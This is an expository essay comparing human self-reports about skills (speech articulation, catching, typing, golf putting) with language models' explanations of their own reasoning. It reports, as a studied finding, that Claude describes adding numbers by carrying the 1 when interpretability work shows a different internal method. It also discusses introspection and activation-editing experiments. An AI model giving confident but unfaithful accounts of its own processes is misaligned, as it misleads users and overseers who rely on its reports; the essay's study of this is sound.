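# Human self-reports about procedural skills as a baseline for judging AI introspection

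## What a report about a skill claims and how it can be checked

Procedural skills, such as speaking, cycling, typing and reading an X-ray, are abilities that people show by using them but often cannot describe. An attempt to describe one is a self-report, a statement about one's own states, processes or reasons. Psychologists have long checked self-reports against independent records. Their findings are now also relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which produce explanations of how they reached an answer. Anyone deciding how far to trust those explanations needs some idea of how well people do at the same task.

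Performing a task correctly is little evidence that a person or model can correctly describe how they did it. A fluent English speaker pronounces the "r" in "red" correctly, but when asked where her tongue sits, she may describe a position that an image of her mouth would contradict. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, says it adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, as taught in school, but Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude's internal computation and found a different method.

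### Knowing how and being able to tell

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) imagined a good chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player can recite them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position. He has plenty of knowledge that things are so, which psychologists call declarative knowledge, but lacks knowledge how, or procedural knowledge. People can also have a skill without being able to explain it. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle describes a wit who makes good jokes and spots bad ones but cannot give a recipe for them when asked.

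Ryle's main argument for separating knowing how from knowing that is a regress. If an act counted as intelligent only when the agent first considered a suitable rule, nobody could ever start, because considering a rule can itself be done well or stupidly and so would need a prior act of considering. He concludes that a skilled performance is one act done in a certain manner, not a silent recital of rules followed by an act. If so, a performer who explains herself has no recital to report. She has to compose the explanation, which is a separate activity that, as Ryle points out, can itself go well or badly. People already reasoned competently before Aristotle drew up the rules of valid reasoning, which he did by studying their arguments and his own.

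The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out how "intellectualists", who hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, reply to the regress argument. Carl Ginet replies that knowledge can guide action without prior contemplation. For example, a person leaving a room acts on the knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, and need not formulate the thought. Intellectualists also have to explain why a pupil who watches a swimmer, and learns from the instructor that this is a way she could swim too, would still drown. Their usual answer is that someone who can swim grasps the same fact under a "practical mode of presentation", a phrase that critics find obscure. This dispute matters less for the reliability of self-reports than one might expect, because on either view a person can use what she knows without having a description of it ready.

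In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that people can perform a bodily skill while badly misunderstanding how they do it. A cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an idea that is "entirely wrong or grossly imperfect", and still ride happily. On Polanyi's account, the rider attends to the ride by relying on many small muscular acts, which he notices only through their joint result. Polanyi called knowledge of such details tacit. He thought perception works the same way. We recognise an acquaintance at a glance, but any description we can give of the face would usually fit millions of other people.

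Tacit knowledge is not always unconscious. Polanyi's skier is intensely aware of every part of his body as he descends, but cannot state the principle that keeps him upright. At the other extreme, Polanyi cites an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, which the experimenters detected by amplifying its electrical signal a million times. Patient questioning might get something useful out of the skier, but it could reveal nothing about the twitch because the people making it could not feel it.

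Practice can make a skill harder to report. On a widely held account of skill learning, a beginning driver recalls facts one at a time, such as when to press the clutch, when to shift into gear and how slowly to release the clutch. With repetition, the steps merge into a procedure she can carry out without recalling those facts. She can then attend to other things, and she remembers less of what happened along the way. If a learner later asks her for advice, she may repeat what she was taught, which may no longer match what her feet do. Patients with amnesia often keep their skills while losing the memory of particular events, which gives some independent support for this division between facts and procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychologists and neuroscientists have explicitly appealed to Ryle's distinction when discussing their findings.

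### What a report can be about

"How did you do that?" can mean several things. Suppose a cyclist has just taken a bend on a wet road. She may report the outcome, that she stayed upright and kept to her lane. She may report the strategy she followed, such as braking early and looking towards the exit. She may report the factors that mattered, such as the wet surface, and how much each changed what she did. Or she may report the mechanism, the actual sequence of steering movements and weight shifts that kept the bicycle up.

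A rider describing how she took a wet bend can be right about one thing and wrong about another. She is almost certainly right that she stayed upright. She probably did intend to brake early, though a record of her speed could show that she braked halfway round. She may say she was cautious because the road was wet, when she takes every bend that cautiously in any weather. She may be unable to say how she balances, or she may give a confident but wrong explanation. A researcher should score these two responses differently, because only the wrong explanation can mislead.

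An experiment that Polanyi cites shows that people can anticipate an event correctly and still be wrong about which factors prompted them to expect it. The experimenters flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when one of these syllables appeared, but when questioned, they named the wrong syllables.

Studies of language models also differ in which of these things they test. Binder and others asked models to predict their own responses. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that a model could pass such a test by silently computing the response and then reading off whichever feature the question was about. Success therefore shows that the model knows the outcome, but not whether it knows what produced it. Plunkett and colleagues instead asked about factors, such as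 how heavily a model weighs ceiling height when it chooses between two flats. Their paper describes these weights as internal processes, which slightly overstates the case, because two systems could give ceiling height exactly the same weight and compute the choice quite differently.

### Accuracy, grounding and privileged access

Researchers score a self-report against ground truth, which is an independent record or known fact. The report's accuracy is how closely it matches. A report can be accurate without any introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model", a transformer being the usual design for such systems. The model may say this only because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Similarly, a speaker can describe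 how she makes her "r" by repeating what she read in a phonetics textbook. Her report is accurate if her tongue happens to move as the book describes, but she might give the same answer after learning to make the sound another way.

Both reports lack grounding. A report is grounded when it depends causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state changes the report. A grounded report can still be inaccurate. For example, a thermometer that reads three degrees high still rises and falls with the temperature.

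A further requirement is privileged access, which means having information about oneself that an outsider with the same observable evidence lacks. A dancer who checks her posture in the studio mirror gives a grounded report, since the report would change if she moved an arm, but anyone else looking into the mirror could say the same. Lindsey rules out similar reports from models by requiring that the internal state influence the report directly, not through text the model has already written. A model that infers from its own strange answers that someone has tampered with it does not meet this requirement, because any reader of those answers could infer the same.

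Introspection means reporting on one's own states or processes through privileged access. Plunkett and colleagues use the word in this sense, without implying anything about consciousness. Lindsey also requires, among other things, that one internally represent the state as one's own before reporting it. He acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence of such a representation.

People whose introspection fails may still confabulate, which means giving a sincere but false account of their own behaviour based on plausible general beliefs. For a model, "sincere" can mean only that there is no sign of an attempt to mislead. A diner who always takes the first dish on the menu, for example, might say and believe that she chose it because she was in the mood for fish. The same guesswork produces a true account when the person happens to be typical, so confabulation is hard to detect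 from the words alone. Even when a report is accurate, a researcher still has to ask whether a sensible guess would have been as accurate.

### Why a model can repeat human explanations

A language model is a large neural network that developers train to predict text. The program breaks a passage into short pieces, turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which recalculates them. These internal numbers are called activations. The last layer gives a probability for every piece that might come next. The program then picks one, adds it to the passage, and runs again. Developers first train the network on enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then shape it into an assistant (post-training).

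A model learns its methods during training rather than having them written in by hand, and Anthropic says that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. Human writing contains many sums and also explanations of sums, which commonly describe carrying. To predict this text, the model needs a computation that gives the right digits, and it needs to produce the explanations a person would write. The prediction task does not require the explanation to match the computation. Anthropic suggests that this may be why Claude describes the schoolroom method. Training text also includes people talking about their inner lives, and Lindsey warns that models can learn from it how to sound introspective whether or not they are.

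The driver's lesson is out of date, but it once guided how she used the pedals, whereas the explanation a model repeats from text may never have guided any of its arithmetic.

Models can report on some of their activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of activation patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can name when asked what it is thinking about. These patterns account for less than a tenth of its internal activity. In one experiment, researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the pattern for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked only to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

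Claude's ability to write Spanish thus did not depend on the pattern behind its statements about the language, which closely resembles the human division between performing a skill and describing it. However, the researchers found these patterns by searching for activity that makes a word more likely to appear in later output, so their method guaranteed some link with verbal report. The swap is better evidence than the search, because editing a mere by-product would not have changed Claude's answers.

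### Where the ground truth comes from

The simplest ground truth is a recording, such as an image of the tongue, a film of a fielder running for a high ball, or a log of keystrokes. The counterpart for a model is a trace of its activations. Recordings are the most direct evidence of mechanism, but they are never complete. Polanyi made this point about motion studies, arguing that nobody acquires a skill merely by learning its fragments. Anthropic says that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. If a model describes a step that does not appear in the trace, the step may therefore lie in the part of the computation that the method misses.

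To find the factors behind a choice, researchers fit a statistical model to many choices. For example, they offer a person or language model pairs of homes that differ in size, light and quiet, then estimate how much each attribute counts by finding the weights that best predict the choices. In the version that Plunkett and colleagues use, each option scores w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅, where each a is the option's value on one attribute and each w is that attribute's weight, and the chooser takes the option with the higher score. Researchers can then compare the fitted weights with the weights the chooser reports. The fitted weights are estimates based on the assumption that the chooser adds up weighted attributes. If someone simply rejects every home on a main road, the fitted weights would predict her choices fairly well but misdescribe how she makes them.

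Experimenters can remove much of this uncertainty by choosing what will influence the behaviour and asking about it afterwards, as with the shock syllables. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to follow randomly generated preference weights. A model was as likely to end up favouring low ceilings as high ones, so it could not infer its preferences from common sense. Lindsey used concept injection, adding the activation pattern of a known concept to a running model and asking whether it noticed. This method tests grounding directly because the experimenter can withhold the concept on control trials. It also puts the model in a situation unlike any in training or ordinary use, and Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how the results carry over.

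A test of privileged access also needs an observer baseline, which is the score an outsider gets when describing or predicting the same person or model. If strangers can guess a speaker's tongue position as well as she can report it, her accuracy is not evidence that she has inside knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues made this sort of comparison by asking the same questions of the original models, which had not been given the new preferences. Those models' answers were almost unrelated to the weights the trained models were using, so general background knowledge cannot explain the trained models' success. A comparison with an outsider who had watched the trained models choose would have been a stricter test.

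## Speakers' reports of where their tongue is

People move their tongues constantly when they talk but almost never see them, so asking people where their tongue is provides a simple test of whether they can report on a practised skill. Researchers ask speakers whether the tongue is towards the front or back of the mouth, and whether it is high or low. For an "r", they ask whether the tip points up or the body of the tongue bunches towards the palate.

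Researchers can check speakers' reports against images of the tongue. An ultrasound probe under the chin sends sound waves up through the tongue and picks up the echo from its upper surface, producing a moving side view of that surface. Noiray, Iskarous and Whalen (2014), in *Variability in English vowels is comparable in articulation and acoustics*, recorded 127 images a second, with pixels about a millimetre across. The outline alone does not show where in the mouth the tongue is, so they also tracked each speaker's head and had the speaker swallow water, which let the ultrasound reach the hard palate. X-ray films show the tongue, jaw and palate together but expose the speaker to radiation. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows the whole vocal tract without radiation, but the speaker usually has to lie in a noisy scanner. Ultrasound is safe and fairly cheap, so researchers can use it with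 more people.

### Choosing between front and back, high and low

In *Sensory acuity and cross-language phonetic similarity jointly predict second language vowel production*, Li, McAllister and colleagues (2026) gave a "phonetic awareness task" to 40 English-speaking adults who were learning Mandarin and had no training in phonetics. Participants said a consonant, such as the "z" in "zero", three times and chose whether they had made it with the front or the back of the tongue. They then alternated between two vowels, such as those in "hate" and "hoed", and chose which was further back, which was higher or which was lower.

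The average score was 72.5%, and individual scores ranged from 41% to 94%. Someone who guessed every answer would average 50%, so the typical participant knew some of the answers, but the lowest scorers may have known none. If people guess whenever they don't know, a score of 72.5% means they knew about 45% of the answers.

Li and colleagues did not image anyone's tongue, and they do not say which answers they counted as correct. Ayala, Eads and colleagues (2023), in *Auditory and Somatosensory Development for Speech in Later Childhood*, gave the same task to 98 children aged 9 to 15 and marked the vowels using acoustic measurements of other Americans' speech. The vocal tract strengthens certain frequencies, called formants, which depend on its shape. In general, the first formant falls as the tongue rises, and the second rises as the tongue moves forward, so a chart of the two frequencies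 roughly maps tongue positions.

A score on this task measures agreement with a standard description of English, so a speaker who makes a vowel in an unusual way is marked wrong for reporting it correctly. Speakers can also get the right answer by remembering a diagram or working it out from the sound, without feeling where their tongue is. Ayala and colleagues reduced the first risk by leaving out pairs of vowels that overlap on the acoustic chart, but that does not help with the second. Scoring a language model this way would have the same flaw, since Claude's false claim that it carries the 1 when adding would get full marks.

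The children's median score was 73.5%, close to the adults' average. They did best on consonants, with a median of 77.8%, and reached 75% when choosing the higher or lower of two vowels. When they had to choose which vowel was further back, the median fell to 55.6%, little better than guessing. Touch may partly explain why they did better on consonants. *Visual Feedback of Tongue Movement for Novel Speech Sound Learning* suggests that people find the right place for a consonant partly by feeling the tongue touch other parts of the mouth, whereas vowels involve less contact. Touch would not explain why the children judged vowel height better than backness, but the jaw usually drops for low vowels, so they could have judged height by how wide their mouths were open.

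Ayala and colleagues asked both "which is higher?" and "which is lower?" to check that the task was reliable. The children's scores on the two sets of questions correlated at only 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each set had so few questions that one child's score on either is a noisy measure.

### Age and training

In *Tactile awareness in children and adults during the production of isolated syllables* (2001), Lohman and colleagues asked 90 people to imitate syllables containing consonants such as "t", "k", "l" and "r", then describe where their tongue had been. They also answered multiple-choice questions about how high and how far forward the tongue was, and whether it had touched the teeth or anything else. Participants had a line drawing of the mouth to help them. They were in three groups of 30, with average ages of about 7, 11 and 19.

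Everyone could give a description, but scores rose with age and the adults did best. The groups did not differ significantly on "r". Ayala and colleagues tested 9- to 15-year-olds and found a weak correlation with age (0.22), which was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. This does not contradict the earlier result, because their age range was much narrower. Older participants may feel their tongues more precisely, but they may also be better at following the questions, reading the drawing and paying attention.

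The effect of training raises similar doubts. Lohman and Fucci (2000), in *Training in lingual awareness during production of isolated syllables of English*, put the same kinds of question to 30 speech-language pathology students who had studied phonetics and 30 people who had not. The trained group's average score for each sound ranged from 1.87 to 3.2 out of 4, and the untrained group's from 1.5 to 2.4. The trained group had no significant advantage on "r" or "sh". The students may have learned to notice what their tongues were doing, or they may have learned the expected answers. The untrained group has the same size and average age as the adults in the 2001 study, so the two papers may partly describe the same people.

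### How phoneticians misjudged vowel height

The standard descriptions are also open to doubt. Phoneticians traditionally arrange vowels by tongue height, as in the chart of the International Phonetic Alphabet and the "cardinal vowels" of the British phonetician Daniel Jones. Noiray and colleagues point out that these systems assumed a scale of tongue height before anyone could measure it. In X-ray studies published in 1928, G. O. Russell then found speakers whose tongues did not follow the expected order. In 1972, Peter Ladefoged and colleagues reported from X-ray films that many speakers hold the tongue lower for the vowel in "hid" than for the one in "aid", which reverses the traditional order.

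The phoneticians who built this scale were trained observers who had spent years attending to their own speech. One explanation is that they heard vowels as an orderly series and described it as steps in the height of the tongue. If so, their accounts were a form of confabulation. Ladefoged and others also used the X-ray findings to argue that speakers aim at a pattern of sound, and that exactly how they produce it is irrelevant. On that view, a speaker has little need to know where her tongue is, as long as the vowel comes out right.

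This argument assumes that the sounds keep their traditional order even when the tongue does not. Noiray and colleagues say that Ladefoged's group never discussed whether this was true. Noiray's group recorded ultrasound and sound together while seven Americans said "heed", "hid", "aid", "head" and "had" 15 times each. Three of the seven held the tongue higher for "aid" than for "hid", and their acoustic measure of vowel height was reversed too.

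The experimenters nevertheless heard the intended words. The vowel in "aid" lasted about 1.4 times as long as the vowel in "hid", and the formants moved differently in the two vowels. A phonetician who placed "hid" above "aid" for these speakers might therefore have been recognising a familiar vowel and recalling its place on the chart, which is even less like observing the tongue.

The result needs some caution because sound and tongue height did not always go together. The paper's average frequencies also reverse the two vowels for two of the other four speakers, whose tongues followed the traditional order. Dialect may matter too, since a description that is right in one region may be wrong in another. The four speakers with the traditional tongue order were lifelong residents of Connecticut, while the other three had grown up at least partly in Wisconsin, Indiana or Pennsylvania.

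### Bunched and retroflex "r"

Listening helps much less with the American "r". Some speakers curl or raise the tip of the tongue, which makes a retroflex "r". Others keep the tip down and bunch the body of the tongue up towards the palate. Mielke, Baker and Archangeli (2016), in *Individual-level contact limits phonological complexity*, used ultrasound to study 27 American speakers. Sixteen always bunched, two always used a retroflex "r", and nine did both. Most of those nine switched depending on the neighbouring sounds, each in their own pattern.

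Listeners cannot readily tell a bunched "r" from a retroflex one. Both usually narrow the vocal tract at the palate and in the throat, and often somewhat at the lips, and both produce the extremely low third formant that marks an American "r". The formants depend mainly on where the tract is narrow and by how much, so the "r" sounds much the same whether the tip or the body of the tongue does the narrowing. X-ray studies in the 1960s had already found more than two tongue shapes. "Bunched" and "retroflex" are broad labels for a range of shapes, and some fall between the two.

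A speaker who correctly says which "r" she uses is therefore unlikely to have worked it out by ear, but she could still be right by luck. Someone who knew nothing about the 27 speakers and answered "bunched" every time would have been right about every "r" from 16 of them and some from another nine. That guess would have done badly in an earlier Californian study, in which Robert Hagiwara slipped a cotton swab between speakers' teeth to see which part of the tongue it touched. By this method, nine of 15 speakers always used a retroflex "r". The observer baseline therefore has to come from the speaker's own community.

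Diekhoff and Lulich (2022), in *Conceptualizations of the Articulation of Rhotic Sounds in American English*, compared speakers' reports of their tongue position with ultrasound images of their tongues. They interviewed 15 student speech clinicians twice and asked how they made their own "r". The researchers classified the students' verbal descriptions, drawings and ultrasound recordings as bunched or retroflex. The eight students with no experience of teaching "r" to clients often gave inconsistent descriptions, which did not always match the ultrasound.

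This is better evidence about self-report than the phonetic awareness task, because each student's description was compared with the student's own tongue. But the comparison was small, and the students were not randomly assigned to teach. Teaching "r" may have made them examine their own tongues, or students who already understood the sound may have been more likely to teach it. An inconsistent description can also be correct, since a third of the speakers in the study by Mielke and colleagues changed their tongue shape from one word to another. The researchers also interviewed seven clinical educators, who emphasized the groove along the tongue more than the students did. They did not image the educators' tongues, so the study cannot show whether long experience makes people describe their own "r" more accurately.

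These mistakes can affect treatment. *Retroflex Versus Bunched in Treatment for Rhotic Misarticulation* (2014) reports that four children who had trouble with "r" made limited progress when therapists used ultrasound to cue them towards a bunched tongue shape. In a second study, therapists then chose the shape that best helped each child. A clinician who assumes that everyone makes "r" the way she believes she does may give a child unhelpful instructions.

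### Moving the tongue on request

Another way to test awareness is to name a movement and see whether the person can make it. *Tongue Gestures Awareness and Pronunciation Training* describes an experiment in which participants tried to make specified tongue movements while ultrasound recorded their tongues. They found fine control difficult. In a second experiment, participants did better after a short training session in which they watched live ultrasound of their own tongues. A later paper on the same work, *Tongue control and its implication in pronunciation training*, attributes the improvement to visual feedback and concludes that even a short session increases awareness of the tongue.

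The participants could see the ultrasound during training but not during the tests before and after it. The second test therefore measured what they had retained, without the screen to help them correct themselves. But some of the improvement may have come from practicing the movements. Someone can also know exactly where her tongue is and still lack the coordination to move it as asked, so failing this task is weaker evidence of poor awareness than giving a wrong description would be.

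Visual feedback can also improve ordinary pronunciation. *New perspectives on the role of sensory feedback in speech production*, a 2026 editorial, summarises a study by Suemitsu and colleagues in which Japanese speakers practised the American vowel in "had" with a live display of tongue position. As a group, they moved closer to the native sound after 10 to 15 minutes of training in which they heard no native speaker.

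People do have some sense of where their tongues are. Ayala and colleagues also had children speak with a tongue depressor between their teeth while noise masked their voices. Earlier studies had found that speakers in this situation still adjust their tongues to compensate, though usually not completely, so they must be using some information about position other than sound. The children who compensated better also tended to answer more of the front-or-back and high-or-low questions correctly, but the correlation was weak (0.28 in magnitude).

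Li and colleagues found no strong link in adults between how well they answered questions about tongue position and how well they could place the tongue. In the placement task, participants whose hearing was masked tried to put the tongue midway between its positions for the vowels in "had" and "hod". Those who answered the questions well were better at pronouncing a Mandarin vowel that English lacks, but success at the placement task did not predict pronunciation. Li and colleagues suggest that the questions test explicit knowledge about the tongue, while the placement task draws on a more implicit kind of awareness or control. A speaker who cannot say which of two vowels is further back may therefore still use that information when she speaks.

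## Reports of movement: catching, reaching and typing

Speakers rarely see their tongues, which may partly explain why they misdescribe what their tongues do. Fielders should find it easier to describe how they watch a ball, because people can tell whether they are looking up or down. Psychologists also have good evidence about which visual information guides a fielder's running, so they can ask fielders about that information specifically.

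### How a fielder gets to the ball

When a ball comes straight towards a fielder, she has to stay where she is, run forward or run back. According to *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010), she keeps her eyes on the ball and adjusts her running to control how the angle of her gaze above the horizontal changes, so she does not need to calculate where the ball will land.

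Suppose she is already standing where the ball will arrive at eye level. The ball starts at her eye level, travels towards her at horizontal speed v, and takes T seconds to arrive. If we ignore air resistance, at time t the ball is ½gt(T − t) above her eyes, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and v(T − t) away from her horizontally. The tangent of her gaze angle is the height divided by the distance, which is gt/(2v), so it grows at a constant rate. The angle keeps rising too, but more and more slowly. If v is 10 metres a second, she looks up at about 26 degrees after one second, 44 after two and 56 after three. Her gaze keeps rising even while the ball falls, because the ball is also getting closer.

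If the ball is going to land in front of a fielder, her gaze rises and then falls. If it is going over her head, her gaze rises faster and faster towards the end. Air resistance does not change these patterns, so she can use them to correct her speed as she runs. If she is running forward and her gaze starts to drop, she speeds up. If it starts to rise faster and faster, she slows down. By keeping the tangent of her gaze angle rising steadily, she reaches the ball as it comes down, without knowing in advance where it will land.

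Reed and colleagues say that this theory accounts for 99% of the variation in the catching data. The theory covers only balls that come straight at the fielder. Researchers have proposed a different account of how people combine running sideways with running forward or back.

### What catchers say

Reed and colleagues first asked 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games how they would know whether to move for a ball thrown from 20 metres away. Only one, a physics graduate student working the problem out from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he was wrong about how fielders use it. The others said they either relied on "experience" or judged by where the ball peaked. They would stay put if it peaked halfway between them and the thrower, run forward if it peaked closer to the thrower, and run back if it peaked closer to them.

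That method would not work. Fielders set off in the right direction before the ball reaches its peak, and they could not tell when it peaked, because their gaze rises smoothly throughout. Air resistance also makes the flight lopsided, so the peak would be a poor guide to where the ball will land even if fielders could see it.

People may not have thought to mention their gaze, so the researchers explained the angle to 24 students and asked how it would change as they watched balls thrown from 8 metres away. Some would fall short or fly overhead, and the students would catch others low, high or in front of their eyes. A basically accurate description scored 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

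Average scores ranged from 98% for the easiest case to 28% for the ball caught at eye level, which produces the pattern fielders try to maintain. In that case, most students thought their gaze would go up and then down, and they were about as confident of this as of their other answers. Those who played for the university or their region did no better than the rest. Three judges marked the descriptions, and the paper reports low agreement between them (0.21, where 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages are less trustworthy than the large gap between them.

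In the last experiment, nine people got much more help. They paid attention to their gaze while catching balls, and after each throw they chose one of seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. The researchers filmed the ball and the catcher from the side so they could check each answer. On the catch closest to eye level, one person correctly chose "up at a decreasing rate". Random choices would have produced one or two correct answers. Six people said that their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said that it had dropped dramatically at the last moment, though the film showed it rising.

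The six who said "constant" were not far wrong, because the rise slows down. Reed and colleagues reply that fielders in earlier work used changes at even steeper angles to control their running, so the changes must be detectable. But this shows only that the changes can guide running, and people might still be unable to notice them consciously. The two who reported a sudden drop were much further off.

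More prompting may have helped a little. The average score at eye level was 28% for people who described an imagined catch in their own words, and 53% for a different group who chose from a list just after a real catch. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

### Knowledge or a lucky theory

Reed and colleagues suspect that catchers scored well on the other throws by picturing the flight from the side and assuming that their gaze rises and falls with the ball. If so, the high scores don't show that they knew how their gaze moved. The assumption gives the right answer for a ball that falls short, since the gaze and the ball both go up and then down. It is also obvious that someone watching a ball pass overhead ends up looking upwards. The assumption fails when the ball arrives at eye level, which is where most people went wrong.

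The confidence ratings support this explanation. If people had used real knowledge for some throws and guessed for others, they should have felt less sure of the guesses, but their confidence hardly varied. An outsider who made the same assumption about the ball would presumably have scored about as well, so even the correct answers are not evidence of privileged access.

Fielders might be controlling, and aware of, some other quantity that changes with the angle of gaze. Reed and colleagues argue that this quantity would have to be so closely related to the angle that anyone conscious of it could easily work out the right answer. Their argument assumes that people would make this inference when asked, which they may not.

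A fielder can follow a rule without having it stored in words. Reed and colleagues describe a neural network that received the changing gaze angle as input and controlled how fast a simulated fielder ran. Its designers started with many simple variants, kept those that got closest to the ball and mixed their structures to make the next generation. After about 50 generations, the network made the fielder run so that the angle rose at a decreasing rate, although nobody had given it that rule. Reed and colleagues think the brain, like the network, holds the rule in the strengths of its connections. If so, a catcher who is asked how she does it has no verbal version of the rule to recall.

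A language model also stores what it has learned in connection strengths. When Claude said it carried the 1, it described a plausible method that it had not used, as the catchers did. Carrying the 1 would produce the right sum, though, whereas a fielder who ran so that her gaze went up and then down would miss the ball.

### Steering a hidden hand

People can also be wrong about where their own hand has just gone. In Fourneret and Jeannerod's *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects* (1998), participants used a stylus to draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and reflected the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer secretly tilted the line to one side. If it tilted the line 10 degrees to the right, the person had to steer 10 degrees to the left to make it look straight.

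People made the corrections without realising that their hands had gone off to the side. When asked which way the hand had moved, they tended to say that it had gone more or less straight. This answer matched both the line they saw and the line they meant to draw, so it is hard to tell which they were reporting. Either way, the report was not grounded in the movement, because it stayed largely the same when the hand changed direction.

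People notice larger distortions. *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* describes a tracking task in which the researchers rotated the visual feedback by 20 or 60 degrees. At 20 degrees, participants made larger errors and changed direction more, but could not tell that anything was different. They noticed the 60-degree rotation. When the researchers removed the distortion partway through a movement, only the 60-degree rotation continued to affect how participants moved. Awareness was therefore associated with a difference in later movement, but a 60-degree rotation is also a bigger disturbance to recover from.

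Awareness can also come too late to explain a movement. In an experiment by Castiello and colleagues (1991), people reaching for a target that unexpectedly jumped became aware of the jump about 300 milliseconds after their hands had begun to correct for it. A participant could truthfully say that the target jumped and that she moved her hand towards it, but she would be wrong to say that she moved because she had noticed the jump.

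### What typists know about the keyboard

Typing is easy to check because a computer can record every keystroke. In *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013) found that skilled typists' knowledge of key locations is incomplete and often wrong. According to the lead author's university, Vanderbilt (2013), 100 people took a typing test and then had 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a drawing of a blank keyboard. They typed 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy, but placed an average of only 15 letters correctly.

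Fifteen out of 26 is still far better than guessing, since someone who filled in the letters at random would get about one right. Typists did better, at 79%, when the researchers asked for the position of one letter at a time. A typist might manage this by imagining typing the letter and noticing where she would move her finger. She would then be using the skill itself, much as a model can predict its own answer by working it out internally. In an earlier study by Liu, Crump and Logan (2010), typists were also poor at estimating the distances and angles between keys.

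Snyder and colleagues tested the usual account of skill learning, in which typists start out knowing the layout and lose that knowledge as typing becomes automatic. They had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which has the letters in different places. After about two hours of practice, the typists could place an average of 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard. They did no better or worse on the ordinary keyboard, which they had used for about 12 years.

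Gordon Logan, who supervised the research, concluded that typists cannot say where the keys are because they never consciously learn the layout. This overstates the case, since people who can place 17 letters after two hours have learned something they can report. But the result counts against the idea that typists begin with a complete mental map of the keyboard and lose it through years of practice. The way people learn may also matter. Logan recalls that when he was a boy, typing classes began by making pupils memorise the keyboard, whereas many people now pick up typing by trial and error.

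### When the screen and the fingers disagree

A typist who cannot draw the keyboard might still know what she has just typed. Logan and Matthew Crump (2010) tested this with a program that corrected some of typists' mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into some words they had typed correctly. When asked whether they had made an error, typists tended to go by the screen, taking the blame for inserted mistakes and credit for corrected words.

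Typists usually slow down briefly after hitting a wrong key, and these typists did so even when the screen showed the word spelled correctly. They did not slow down when the screen showed an error they had not made. So a typist could report that she had typed a word correctly even though the timing of her keystrokes showed that some part of her had registered the error.

Logan and Crump explain this with two nested control loops. The outer loop selects the words to type and checks that they appear on the screen. It passes each word to the inner loop, which turns it into keystrokes and checks them by the feel of the fingers on the keys. The outer loop needs no information about where the "k" is or which finger will press it. If a typist's spoken answers come from the outer loop, she can say which word she meant to type but has to rely on the screen to know whether she typed it. That works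 well in everyday use because the screen shows what she typed.

Like Anthropic's swap of "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude, Logan and Crump's experiment changed the report but left the skill largely intact. However, Anthropic edited Claude's internal state, while Logan and Crump changed only what the typists could see.

### Why expert golfers describe less of a putt

Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr (2001) asked novice and expert golfers to describe putting in general and then to describe their last putt. Experts gave longer general descriptions than novices but said less about their last putt. Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, note that novices listed about two more steps than experts involving the mechanics of the stroke, such as the swing and the position of the hands.

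Psychologists call this loss of detail expertise-induced amnesia. The proposed explanation, as with practised drivers, is that experts no longer attend to each step. A later experiment by Beilock and others supports this. Experienced golfers putted just as accurately while listening for particular words, and afterwards they recognised more of the words than novices did, so they apparently had attention to spare. When the researchers gave them an S-shaped, oddly weighted putter that disrupted their usual stroke, the golfers' accounts of individual putts became much more detailed.

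Arsal and colleagues doubt that Beilock and Carr's method captured what the golfers were thinking. Beilock and Carr asked them to describe the putt so that a friend "could perform the same putt", which amounts to asking for a lesson. Experts could have drawn on what instructors had told them, or chosen what they thought a friend would need. They also wrote their descriptions after at least 70 putts, and in one experiment every putt was from the same spot, whereas a player on a golf course normally gets only one attempt from any position.

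The number of steps in a description is also a poor measure of its accuracy. A novice may describe her swing at length and get it wrong, while an expert who says only that she aimed left of the hole may be right. The experts' longer general descriptions show that they know more about putting, but a well-read golfer who putts badly could know just as much. Researchers would have to compare the descriptions with film of each stroke to find out whether either group described its own movements correctly.

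### Whether experts think while they play

Some philosophers and psychologists conclude from such evidence that experts perform best without thinking. The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former professional ballet dancer, argues instead that experts often think about what they are doing, and that this need not harm their performance. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain (2016) likewise hold that thought contributes to almost all skilled action, but is needed more at some levels than at others. A driver can leave brake pressure largely to habit, because the pedal works much the same way every time, but she still has to think about the traffic, which keeps changing.

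Arsal and colleagues tested whether better golfers think less when they putt. They asked 26 more-skilled and 26 less-skilled golfers to say their thoughts aloud while putting from about one metre and two metres. The more-skilled golfers voiced more thoughts overall, and both groups voiced more on the longer, harder putts. But the groups did not differ significantly in how many thoughts they voiced about the mechanics of the movement.

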